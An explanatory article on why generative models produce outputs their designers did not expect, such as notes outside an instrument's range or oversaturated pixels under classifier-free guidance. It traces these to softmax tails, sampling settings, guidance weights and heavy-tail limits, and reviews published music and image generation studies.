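# Why generative models produce outputs their designers did not expect, and how training data sets the limits

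## What a generative model learns, and what it means to exceed a range

A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as text, images or music. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the task that all such models share. Designers start with a finite set of examples and assume that they come from an unknown probability distribution, called the training distribution. They then adjust a neural network until its distribution is as close as possible to the training distribution. The model produces a new item by drawing a sample from the network's distribution.

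The designers of a generative model choose the output format, the examples and a measure of how close the model comes to those examples, but they don't write rules for what makes a tune or a hand. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called its parameters, until it does well on that measure. Most of the outputs that have surprised people came from sequence models, which build an item piece by piece, or diffusion models, which clean up random noise.

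### Predicting the next token

A sequence model treats an item as a row of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Bjare, Lattner and Widmer (2023) split 45,849 Irish folk tunes into tokens in *Exploring Sampling Techniques for Generating Melodies with a Transformer Language Model*. They used tokens for the start of a bar, the time signature, and each note's place in the bar, pitch and duration.

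From the tokens so far, the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and −5, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.004%. The exponential function is never zero, so every token gets a probability above zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) lists this as a limitation of softmax.

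Training lowers the following quantity, the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

θ stands for the network's parameters, N for the number of tokens in the training data, and xᵢ for the token that actually occurs at position i. The term p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to that token on the basis of the ones before it. A probability of 50% on the actual token costs 0.69, and a probability of 1% costs 4.6. On tunes that they had kept out of training, Bjare and colleagues measured a loss of 0.30. If that figure is per token and in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 74% (a geometric mean).

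A program generates output by sampling one token from the probabilities, appending it to the row and running the network again. Every sampled token, even an unlikely one, becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

### Removing noise

A diffusion model works on the whole item at once. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, scaled the pixel values of images from 0–255 to the interval from −1 to 1 and mixed in random noise over 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the image remained. At step t the noisy image is

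xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is noise from a normal distribution (one random number for each colour value of each pixel), and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network learns to estimate the noise, and its loss is

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖² ]

In this formula, ε_θ(xₜ, t) is the network's estimate of the noise, the squared double bars sum the squared errors over all values in the image, and E is the average over training images, noise draws and steps. For example, if a pixel has a clean value of 0.5, ᾱₜ is 0.64 and the noise is 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network receives 1.0 and the step number and estimates the noise as 0.7 instead of 1, the squared error is 0.09.

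To generate an output, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step it subtracts part of the estimated noise, then adds a little fresh noise on every step but the last.

The network can also be seen as estimating a score function. For a distribution p, the score is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction in which a sample becomes more probable, and how steeply. Dividing the noise estimate by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) gives an estimate of this score. If 0.5 were the only clean value in the data, the score at the noisy value 1.0 would be −1/0.6, or about −1.7, and the minus sign means that smaller values are more probable. When the data contain many clean images, the same noisy image could have come from several of them, and the network minimizes its squared error by returning an average over the candidates.

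Diffusion can also be adapted to discrete tokens. In *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use masking instead of noise. A mask symbol replaces more of the music tokens at each step, and the network learns to predict the originals. A single system can also combine next-token prediction with a diffusion-like method. The song generator in *YuE2* (2026) writes a score and a stream of music tokens by next-token prediction, then produces the sound by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns the path from noise to data. Its training loss is 0.25 times the next-token loss plus the flow-matching loss.

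### Representable, observed and intended range

MIDI, the standard digital format for notes, numbers pitches from 0 to 127, one per semitone. This is the representable range, everything the output format can express. It is wider than most music needs. Pitch 0 is about 8 vibrations per second, too low for people to hear as a tone. The piano task in *A Traditional Approach to Symbolic Piano Continuation* (2025) allows all 128 values, although a piano has 88 keys.

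Suppose designers want a model that generates guitar melodies. *A Machine Learning Approach for MIDI to Guitar Tablature Conversion* (2025) assumes a six-string guitar in standard tuning with 24 frets. The guitar's lowest open string is MIDI pitch 40 and its highest is 64. The 24 frets add 24 semitones, so the top note is 88. Many guitars have fewer frets and a slightly lower top note. Suppose also that the designers train their model on folk melodies that use only the pitches from 55 to 79.

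| Range | What sets it | Pitches | Number of pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representable | The output format | 0–127 | 128 |
| Intended | The designers' purpose | 40–88 | 49 |
| Observed | The training melodies | 55–79 | 25 |

Generated pitches of 84 and 30 are both absent from the data. A guitar can play 84, but no guitar in normal tuning can play 30.

Training fits the model to the observed range, and the loss contains no term that distinguishes 84 from 30. If a model matches the melodies exactly, except that it moves 1% of its probability to pitches that never occur in them, each pitch that does occur gets 0.99 times its proper probability, and the loss rises by −log 0.99, about 0.01. The rise is the same whether the stray 1% lies on 84, 30 or 127. As Lai and colleagues point out, a model that gives zero probability to something in the data has an infinite loss, so this kind of training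 pushes a model to cover everything in the data and only lightly penalises a small amount of probability placed outside it.

A distribution's support is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary more than zero probability, so the support of a next-token model, taken strictly, equals the representable range and is little help in predicting what the model will usually do. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a threshold, counting an output as outside the support of the data when its probability there is zero or vanishingly small, and this looser definition is more useful in practice.

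Designers who want to enforce or measure an intended range have to specify it outside the data. They can build it into the format, as *Generative Modeling of Bach-Style Symbolic Music* (2026) does by giving its baseline model 88 possible values for a note, so 40 of the MIDI pitches cannot occur. They can also define it in a separate formula. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026) scores a piece by how well its notes keep to one octave, for instance pitches 72 to 83. A note inside the interval scores 100, a note one octave outside it scores about 90, and the piece's score is the average over its notes. *YuE2* uses output masks to stop the written score and the music tokens from using each other's symbols, but it applies no grammar rules when sampling the written score.

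An intended range often limits how values can be combined, as well as setting a minimum and maximum. Pitches 41 and 42 are both playable on a guitar, but only on the lowest string, so a player can't sound them together. Nor can a six-string guitar play a seven-note chord, whatever its pitches. Designers seldom write down such conditions until an output violates one.

### Four ways of going beyond expectation

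People use "hallucination" and "glitch" for several things that have largely unrelated mechanisms. *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest early experiments, which used training sets of simple images with one feature controlled at a time. The distinctions it draws also apply to token and diffusion models, but its numbers do not, because the experiments used two older families of model, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders.

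A generative model can output values outside the range of its training data. When every training image showed exactly six dots, the models of Zhao and colleagues drew between four and nine. In a token model, out-of-range values usually occur because softmax gives every symbol at least a small probability. *METEOR* (2024), for example, counts the notes that an orchestral model writes outside an instrument's range. In a model with continuous outputs, out-of-range values occur because of how the learned function extrapolates beyond the data.

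A value can also fall in a gap between clusters (called modes in statistics). Zhao and colleagues trained models on discs that were each either 30% or 40% red. The models most often drew discs that were about 35% red, a value that never appeared in training. When the clusters were at 30% and 90%, the outputs stayed around those two values. Aithal and colleagues also found samples between neighbouring clusters in diffusion models. They attribute these samples to the smoothness of the network, which cannot switch abruptly from one cluster to the next as the true score function does.

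A model can combine familiar features in a new way. For example, a model that has seen red cubes, red spheres and yellow spheres may draw a yellow cube. Zhao and colleagues found that this depended on the variety in the training data. Their models reproduced the training combinations when there were about 20, and began to produce others when there were about 80. Whether a model produces new combinations depends on how tightly the network ties features together, so a wider range of values or a smoother function does not directly affect it.

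A loss of musical form is noticeable only over a long output. Every note of a tune can lie between 55 and 79 and every bar can sound right, while the opening theme never returns and the piece wanders off. Checking single values cannot detect this. Bjare and colleagues compared bars up to 38 bars apart to test whether generated tunes repeat themselves as much as real ones. Form decays over long outputs because each sampled token feeds into the next prediction, and because relations between distant parts take a lot of computation to model. Xu and colleagues call long-term structure, together with fine timing, a core problem of the field.

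The cause of a fault is not always clear from the output. Aithal and colleagues explain six-fingered hands as values in a gap between clusters, whereas *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) attributes wrong numbers of limbs to networks that determine fine detail from too small a surrounding area of the image.

### Why an unseen output need not be an error

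The 25 pitches in the folk melodies allow about 5 × 10⁴⁴ different sequences of 32 notes, before any choice of rhythm. Most of these are poor tunes, but even if only a tiny fraction were good, the good ones would far outnumber any collection of real tunes. A model that could write only what is in its data would only be copying, and Kamb and Ganguli show that a diffusion model would do this if it fit a finite training set perfectly.

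The standard test of a generative model assumes that it can generalise, which here means giving probability to examples it was not trained on. Bjare and colleagues kept a twelfth of the tunes for testing and put all versions of a tune on the same side of the split. A model that gave probability only to its training tunes would have had an infinite loss on the test set.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) builds this requirement into its definition of the task. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. From some point on, the algorithm must produce only strings in the language that the opponent has not yet shown. The algorithm never sees an example of a string outside the language and never learns whether its outputs were right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that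 an algorithm can succeed for every countable list of languages, even though identifying the opponent's language is impossible in general.

They illustrate the difficulty with two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. Both fit any number of even-length examples. Similarly, the notes in the folk melodies, which run from 55 to 79, fit both the rule "nothing above 79" and the rule "anything a guitar can play". An algorithm can avoid errors under both rules by keeping to the narrower set, and the general proof relies on a similarly cautious strategy. This strategy sacrifices breadth, because the outputs may come from an ever smaller part of what is allowed. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how much breadth an algorithm can keep while still guaranteeing that its output is eventually valid. These are worst-case results about an abstract game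 without neural networks or probabilities, so they do not predict how often a real model errs, but they explain why positive examples alone cannot determine where the limit lies.

Some researchers want a model to produce outputs unlike its training data. In *Out-of-Class Novelty Generation*, Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçi (2017) defined creativity as novelty outside the training distribution. They withheld entire classes of objects during training, searched for models that would generate objects of those classes anyway, and found some. By their standard, a model that stayed within its training classes had failed. The designers of the guitar model would instead check each new pitch against the limits of 40 and 88, which they would have to supply themselves.

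## Why music models write notes outside an instrument's range

A model that writes guitar melodies in MIDI chooses among 128 pitches at every note, and a guitar in normal tuning cannot play 79 of them. Training makes those 79 pitches unlikely but not impossible, so some of them turn up in a long enough piece. The number depends mostly on how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each note and on the sampling settings.

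### From logits to a sampled pitch

To write a note, the network first computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The program then divides all the logits by a number called the temperature, T, before it applies softmax, as *HPC-Coder* (2023), a paper on models that write computer code, describes:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Finally, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities. This is like dividing a line of length 1 into segments, where every token has a segment as long as its probability, however small. The program picks a random point on the line, and the token whose segment contains that point becomes the next note.

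A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. At temperature T, a token whose logit is d below the top one gets exp(−d/T) times the top token's probability.

### Why training never reaches zero

At a position where the actual next token is y, the loss is

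L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its gradient with respect to the logit of token i is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i = y, and pᵢ for every other token.

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so it raises the logit of the token that occurred and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier example, the three tokens had probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.004%. If the first token is the correct one, the gradients are −0.12, 0.12 and 0.00004, so training lowers the second token's logit about 3,000 times as much as the third's.

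Training therefore lowers the logit of a pitch that never occurs in the data more slowly as the pitch becomes less likely. If the other logits stay fixed and one other pitch has nearly all the probability, the probability of the unseen pitch falls roughly as 1 divided by the number of updates. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 then takes about as many updates as reaching 1 in 10,000 did. The speed will differ in a real network because it computes all its logits from shared weights and most training procedures rescale the updates, but the probability stays above zero.

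A pitch can be common in the training data but outside the range of the instrument playing. Orchestral music has many low notes, written for cellos, bassoons and double basses. Training lowers the logit of a low note at positions in a flute part and raises it at many positions in a cello part. The model can learn the flute's lower limit only by associating pitch with instrument. Where that association is weak, a note below the flute's range may get much more probability in a flute part than a pitch that never appears in the data.

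### How small probabilities add up over a piece

Suppose one unplayable pitch always has a logit 10 below that of a single dominant pitch, and the remaining tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1, the unplayable pitch has probability exp(−10), or about 0.000045. If a piece has 2,000 notes and each is an independent draw, the chance that the pitch occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000045)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 9%. At temperature 1.5, the gap shrinks to 6.67 and the chance rises to about 92%.

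| Temperature | Probability at each note | Expected number in 2,000 notes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000004 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.000045 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0013 | 2.5 | 92% |

That calculation covers one pitch, but the guitar has 79 unplayable ones. If all 79 lie 10 logits below the dominant pitch, their combined probability is about 0.36% at temperature 1, which gives about 7 unplayable notes in the piece. At temperature 1.5, it is about 9%, which gives about 180. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes the poor quality of text sampled from a language model's full distribution to the same effect. Tens of thousands of tokens, each with a relatively low probability, together make up too large a share of the distribution. Music has a much shorter tail, because there are only 128 pitches, but a piece with thousands of notes has many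 chances to include a pitch from it.

The example assumes that the gap is the same at every note and that the draws are independent. In practice the gap varies, and the few places where the model is uncertain can account for most of the stray notes. If the gap for the single unplayable pitch is 5 at 20 of the notes and 10 at the other 1,980, then at temperature 1 the 20 uncertain notes contribute 0.13 expected strays and the other 1,980 contribute 0.09. The draws are not independent either. *HPC-Coder* warns that a token from the tail can throw off the tokens after it, so stray notes may well come in runs.

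### Cutting off the tail

Lowering the temperature makes the tokens in the tail less probable, but they can still be sampled. Two other common methods give some of those tokens a probability of zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) points out that k directly controls the size of the resulting distribution's support, which is the set of tokens that can still be sampled.

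Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced, fixes the amount of probability to keep. It sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest set whose sum passes a threshold, for example 0.95. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) calls this tail pruning and writes it as

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ / Σ_{j∈S} pⱼ if token i is in S, and 0 otherwise

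where S is the set of tokens that survive. With probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.004%, top-k sampling with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 both remove the third token.

Top-k and nucleus sampling respond differently to changes in the model's certainty. If k is 10 and only one pitch makes sense, top-k sampling keeps nine candidates from the tail. If 25 pitches would work, it discards 15 of them. Nucleus sampling keeps more candidates when the probability is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated. In text, it usually keeps between one and a thousand tokens. A tight cut also has a drawback. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found that text from top-k sampling was more predictable than human writing and less varied in vocabulary.

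Neither method contains any information about guitars. In the earlier example, the 79 unplayable pitches are each 10 logits below the dominant one. With a nucleus threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the dominant pitch has 99.6% of the probability, so it is the only pitch in the nucleus and no unplayable note can occur. At temperature 1.5, its share falls to 91%. If the program applies the temperature before the cut, the nucleus must include 36 of the unplayable pitches to pass 95%, and about 4% of the notes will still be unplayable. A model that is uncertain to begin with produces an equally flat distribution at temperature 1, with the same result. Only a rule that masks the unplayable pitches excludes them at every level of certainty.

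### Pitch outliers and crowded chords in SMDIM

The same arithmetic applies to masked diffusion, because the network also gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position it fills. Xu and colleagues published an analysis of failures in SMDIM, a masked diffusion system, in March 2026.

SMDIM starts from a row of mask symbols and replaces them with music tokens over 1,024 steps. Xu and colleagues trained it on rows of 2,048 tokens in a format called REMI, which encodes features such as each note's length and place in the bar. Most of the network consists of Mamba layers, which carry information across the piece and require computation in proportion to the row's length. A smaller number of attention layers, which compare every pair of tokens, restore local detail. Training took 12 hours on two graphics cards.

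The study used three music collections. MAESTRO has about 200 hours of Western classical piano performances, POP909 has about 60 hours of Chinese pop songs for piano, and FolkDB has 11 hours of traditional Chinese music.

Some SMDIM outputs contain notes that Xu and colleagues judged to be far above or below the usual range of a melody. Two of their three collections are piano music, so a pianist could perhaps play some of these notes, even though they make no musical sense. The researchers attributed the notes to an "effectively unbounded" space of pitch tokens, high uncertainty during sampling, and the lack of a training term that discourages extreme pitches.

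The first reason Xu and colleagues give is wrong as stated. Their definition of the task draws every token from a finite vocabulary, and the MIDI format from which REMI derives has 128 pitches. A larger vocabulary lengthens the tail, but going from the 88 keys of a piano to all 128 pitches adds only 40 tokens. The other two reasons fit the behaviour of softmax well, since stray notes are most likely where the distribution is flat and the usual loss treats an unplayable pitch like any other unseen one. But Xu and colleagues did not test any of the three. They did not count the outliers, report how uncertain the network was at those notes, or train a comparison model with fewer pitches or with a penalty on extreme ones. Their explanation is plausible, and an experiment to confirm it would take few resources.

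The main measurements of SMDIM's output would not have revealed the problem. They compared the distribution of pitch ranges in generated and real music on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. SMDIM scored 0.866 on MAESTRO, 0.906 on POP909 and 0.901 on FolkDB. Real pieces scored 0.909, 0.869 and 0.914 on the same measure, so the generated pop songs scored higher than the real ones. A few out-of-range notes hardly change an average like this, although a listener would notice them at once.

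SMDIM also placed too many notes at the same moment, which produced thick chords with no recognisable harmony. Xu and colleagues found these chords mostly in rhythmically complex passages and late in long outputs, and suggest that the model lacks an effective way to keep harmonies sparse and voices separate. A third failure, the loss of musical form towards the end of a piece, has other causes.

A chord can have too many notes even when each one is a likely pitch, so tail probabilities alone cannot explain crowded chords. In a next-token model, a chord keeps growing for as long as the program samples another note at the same position. If the chance of one more note were 60% each time, regardless of how many the chord already had, about 0.6% of chords would have more than ten notes. At 80%, about 11% would. A modest error in the probability of adding a note is therefore enough to produce crowded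 chords, and top-k or nucleus sampling will not remove it, because "one more note" is never in the tail.

SMDIM fills positions in no fixed order, so this calculation does not apply to it directly. Its network predicts each masked position separately, so it chooses notes in the same step independently of each other, which could cause an occasional clash. But SMDIM fills in 2,048 tokens over 1,024 steps, an average of only two per step, so this is unlikely to produce a chord of a dozen notes by itself.

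### How often generated notes miss the range

*METEOR*, from 2024, reports rates of out-of-range notes for individual instruments. The system rewrites an existing piece for other instruments and learned from about 46,000 multi-part pieces. It splits each pitch into two tokens, one for the note's name and one for its octave. To test whether the model stayed within an instrument's range, its developers gave the melody to one instrument, fixed the name and length of every melody note, and let the model choose only the octave.

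| Instrument | Range | Average generated pitch | Notes out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flute | B3–C7 | D5 | 0.0% |
| Bassoon | B♭1–B4 | B♭2 | 4.8% |
| Trumpet | F♯3–C6 | G4 | 4.3% |
| Violin | G3–B7 | C5 | 1.6% |
| Cello | C2–A5 | F3 | 3.8% |

The model placed each instrument in roughly the right register, but up to one note in 21 fell outside the instrument's range. It made these errors by combining octave tokens that are common in orchestral music with the wrong instruments. The size of an octave may also contribute, because an error in the octave token moves a note by at least 12 semitones. The bassoon and trumpet had the highest error rates, and their average notes were only 12 and 13 semitones above the bottom of their ranges. The cello is an exception, because its average note was 17 semitones above the bottom of its range and 3.8% of its notes were still out of range.

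The evidence is limited because the developers generated only five extracts, all from the same reference piece, and gave no figure for parts written by people. The model also chose only the octave, which is easier than writing a melody from scratch, so the rates are a poor guide to what it would do on that harder task.

In a newer and larger test, *Text2Score* (Bhandari, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave five systems 238 written requests for classical, jazz and film music. The paper's own system, also called Text2Score, uses a language model (GPT-5.1) to turn the request into a plan for the bars, then a second network, trained on 621,396 pieces, to write the notes. ComposerX uses several copies of a language model, also GPT-5.1 in this test, to write the score directly, without any special training in music. The other three, MIDI-LLM, Text2midi-InferAlign and MIDILM, are networks trained to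 turn text straight into MIDI.

Besides range, the test checked two limits on combinations of notes. It flagged a chord if its highest and lowest notes were further apart than a player can reach, which for piano meant 15 semitones. For instruments that play one note at a time, such as the flute and trumpet, it flagged every moment when the part had two or more notes at once. The table shows the share of violations, which is 100% minus the scores Bhandari and colleagues report.

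| System | Notes outside the range | Chords too wide to play | Several notes at once on a single-note instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Score | 2.3% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Text2midi-InferAlign | 3.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| MIDI-LLM | 4.2% | 4.7% | 30.0% |
| MIDILM | 6.3% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| ComposerX | 14.9% | 1.3% | 9.0% |

All five systems write notes that the instrument cannot play, and the best of them does so about once in every 44 notes. Three of the systems write MIDI, while Text2Score and ComposerX write ABC notation, which spells out music in ordinary characters. In ABC, each comma after a letter lowers the note by an octave, so the format has no lowest pitch. The phrase "effectively unbounded" would describe ABC better than it describes SMDIM's tokens.

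Text2Score's plan includes the lowest and highest pitch for a bar, but the network still wrote notes outside the instrument's range. Because the plan is only an input to the network, it can make an unplayable note less likely but not impossible. As Bhandari and colleagues define it, the plan also has one pitch range for the whole bar, so in a bar for flute and cello the range would cover both instruments, and the network would have to infer which notes belong to which. When they replaced GPT-5.1 with four smaller language models, the share of notes outside the range stayed between 2.1% and 4.7%. They conclude that playability depends mainly on the network that writes the notes.

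ComposerX's high rate is harder to interpret because half of its outputs were not valid files, and the test covered only the valid ones. *CoComposer* (2025), an earlier paper, reports that ComposerX's developers had already noticed the fault and gave the example of double bass notes above the instrument's upper limit of F4. A language model's training data almost certainly includes the double bass's range in many places, so the model probably learned the range but failed to apply it while writing hundreds of notes. Bhandari and colleagues interpret the results similarly, suggesting that language models handle physical limits well when they state them in a plan but often fail to apply them when they write the notes directly.

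These percentages are not closely comparable with *METEOR*'s because the tasks differ and the range limits may differ too. An orchestration textbook, a beginner's chart and a virtuoso would each give a different highest note for the violin, and moving a limit by a few semitones can change the percentage considerably. Bhandari and colleagues also designed both the test and the system that did best in it.

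### Impossible notes in generated audio

Commercial music generators such as Suno and Udio produce sound, with no written notes to check. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) collected 361,166 tracks to test programs that detect AI-generated music. These include 179,224 tracks from ten generators and 19,903 by human musicians, plus altered and mixed versions. While looking for telltale faults, they found guitar notes outside MIDI pitches 40 to 88, piano passages with more than ten notes at once, and wind instrument lines that leave the player no time to breathe.

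Liu and colleagues give examples of these faults but no rates, so the benchmark cannot show whether the faults occur in one track in ten or one in a thousand. They attribute the faults to models learning which notes occur together without representing instruments or players' bodies. This explanation agrees with the results for written music, but the softmax argument about pitch tokens does not apply directly to audio. MusicGen, one of the ten generators, predicts tokens that stand for short slices of compressed sound, and no single token corresponds to a pitch. An impossible guitar note in its output is a guitar-like sound, spread over many tokens, at a pitch that guitars do not reach.

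Liu and colleagues also do not explain how they obtained the individual notes. Counting the notes in a recording requires transcribing it, by ear or with a program. They name a tool for extracting chords, which they applied to 30 rock tracks from Suno and Udio in a separate analysis of harmony, but chord names are not enough to show that a guitar played pitch 90 or that a pianist struck eleven keys.

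Transcription errors could produce both notes outside an instrument's range and chords with too many notes. A guitar string vibrates at its basic frequency and at multiples of it, and the first multiple sounds an octave higher. If a program mistakes this overtone for a separate note, a playable note at MIDI pitch 80 produces a false one at 92, above the guitar's limit. In the same way, a six-note piano chord could appear to have twelve notes. In tracks with several instruments, the program could also assign notes to the wrong instrument. The lowest string of a bass guitar is pitch 28, and if the program assigns that note to the guitar part, the guitar seems to go an octave too low.

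Even a perfect transcription could make playable music look like a violation. A piano's sustain pedal lets earlier notes ring while the player strikes new ones, so more than ten can sound together. Seven-string guitars go below pitch 40, and studio recordings often layer two guitars or two pianos. Liu and colleagues write that human compositions rarely contain such violations, but they report no count for their own human tracks. Running the same transcription on the human and generated tracks would show how much of the effect comes from the generators.

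## How continuous values run past the training range, or fall short of it

A music model that chooses among 128 pitch tokens cannot produce a pitch outside that set. A network that outputs real numbers, such as pixel brightness, wind speed or stock returns, usually has no such limit. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, which can be any number. Designers could end the network with a function that squeezes every output between −1 and 1, but this doesn't suit a diffusion network that estimates noise, because noise from a normal distribution has no maximum.

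Models with continuous outputs can exceed the range of their training data or fail to cover it. Image generators can produce brightness values that no training pixel had, while models of rainfall or stock prices tend to produce too few extreme values.

### How guidance pushes pixels past their limits

A well-trained diffusion network is unlikely to overshoot by itself, because its estimate of the clean image is an average over training images and so stays between −1 and 1. Overshoot often comes from classifier-free guidance, which the program adds during sampling to make an image follow its text prompt more closely.

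For guidance, the network has to make predictions both with and without a caption. During training, the program therefore removes the caption from a small share of the examples, such as 10%. During sampling, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program combines them:

combined = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The conditional prediction uses the caption, the unconditional one does not, and w is the guidance weight. At w = 1, the result is the conditional prediction. Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.5 for a pixel without the caption and 0.7 with it. At w = 7.5, the combined prediction is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.0, twice the highest value in the training images, which is 1. Any weight above 2.5 takes this pixel past 1. The formula multiplies the conditional prediction by 7.5 and the unconditional one by −6.5, and a sum with a negative weight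 can fall outside the range of the values that go into it.

The program usually combines two noise estimates and calculates the clean image from the result. This gives the same answer, because the conversion is linear and the two weights add up to 1.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes this overshoot in Imagen, a text-to-image system developed at Google. Higher guidance weights made the images match their captions better but gave them unnatural, oversaturated colours. The researchers traced the fault to predicted pixel values outside the interval from −1 to 1. The program uses each prediction to build the next, less noisy image, so the network then receives an input unlike anything in its training. The error can grow with each step, and sampling sometimes diverged.

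A brightness of 2.0 would be about 383 on the 0–255 scale of image files, so the program has to save it as 255. Viewers see the overshoot as patches of pure white or garish colour.

### Clipping and rescaling

The simplest remedy, static thresholding, changes every predicted value above 1 to 1 and every value below −1 to −1 at each sampling step. Ho and colleagues used it in 2020 without emphasizing it. Saharia and colleagues found it essential at high guidance weights, where images could otherwise come out blank. Colours still became oversaturated as the weight rose, because thresholding leaves many pixels exactly at the limit.

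Saharia and colleagues therefore introduced dynamic thresholding. At each step, the program sets s to a chosen percentile of the absolute pixel values in the predicted image. If s is greater than 1, the program clips the pixel values to the range −s to s, then divides them by s. The table shows the effect on five pixels when s is 1.5.

| Predicted value | After static thresholding | After dynamic thresholding |
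|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Static thresholding makes the three brightest pixels identical. Dynamic thresholding preserves some of the difference between them but reduces the contrast of pixels already within the range. Saharia and colleagues compared both methods against no thresholding over a range of guidance weights. Dynamic thresholding gave more realistic images that matched their captions better, especially at very high weights. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports an informal observation that dynamic thresholding also prevented saturation when an image replaced the caption as the guide.

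More recent research changes the guidance itself. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) proposed using it during only part of sampling. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Constant guidance gave a Fréchet inception distance of 2.40, and guidance only in the middle part of sampling gave 2.11. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. It doesn't count out-of-range pixels, so the improvement could have other causes.

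Companies rarely publish the sampling settings of their commercial image generators, so it is unclear how many use thresholding today. Many openly available models, including Stable Diffusion, run diffusion on a compressed code instead of pixels. The values in this code have no fixed limits, so clipping at −1 and 1 cannot be applied directly. Alex Goodwin has published a version of dynamic thresholding for Stable Diffusion, which suggests that users of these models still run into the problem.

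### Why generators produce too few extremes

Rainfall, insurance claims and daily stock returns have no sharp limit like the one for pixels. Most values are modest, but a few are very large. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Designers who model such data usually want some outputs beyond the observed range, because the worst storm in two years of records is unlikely to be the worst one possible.

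Many generators draw random numbers from a normal distribution and pass them through a network. If moving the input by any distance d never moves the output by more than L × d, the network is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, which limits its slope. With a single random input z, the output can then differ from its value at z = 0 by more than t only if z is more than t/L from 0. A normal distribution rarely produces a large z, so the network rarely produces an output far from its value at z = 0.

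A standard result in probability, the Gaussian concentration inequality, extends this to any number of independent inputs:

P(|f(z) − E f(z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/2L²)

Here f(z) is one output value, and E f(z) is its average. The table compares this limit for L = 2 with heavy-tailed data, where a value has a 1/t² chance of being at least t from the average.

| Distance from the average | Highest possible chance for the generator | Chance in the data |
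|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 134,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1 in 400 |

Training can make the network steeper, but no finite slope is enough to match the whole tail. To match the data at a distance of 10, the slope L must be at least 3.1. It must be at least 5.5 at a distance of 20, and about 186 at 1,000.

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proved that a Lipschitz function cannot turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output. *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oriol, 2021) used extreme value theory to reach the same conclusion for GANs. Networks can approximate any continuous function, but this guarantee covers only a bounded region of inputs, and extreme outputs depend on inputs far from the centre. The guarantee therefore does not show that a large enough network could generate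 any distribution, as many researchers had assumed.

If the input noise has a limit, so does the output. In *Pareto GAN* (2021), researchers trained a generative adversarial network with uniformly distributed noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails. Every sample the network generated lay between −15 and 15.

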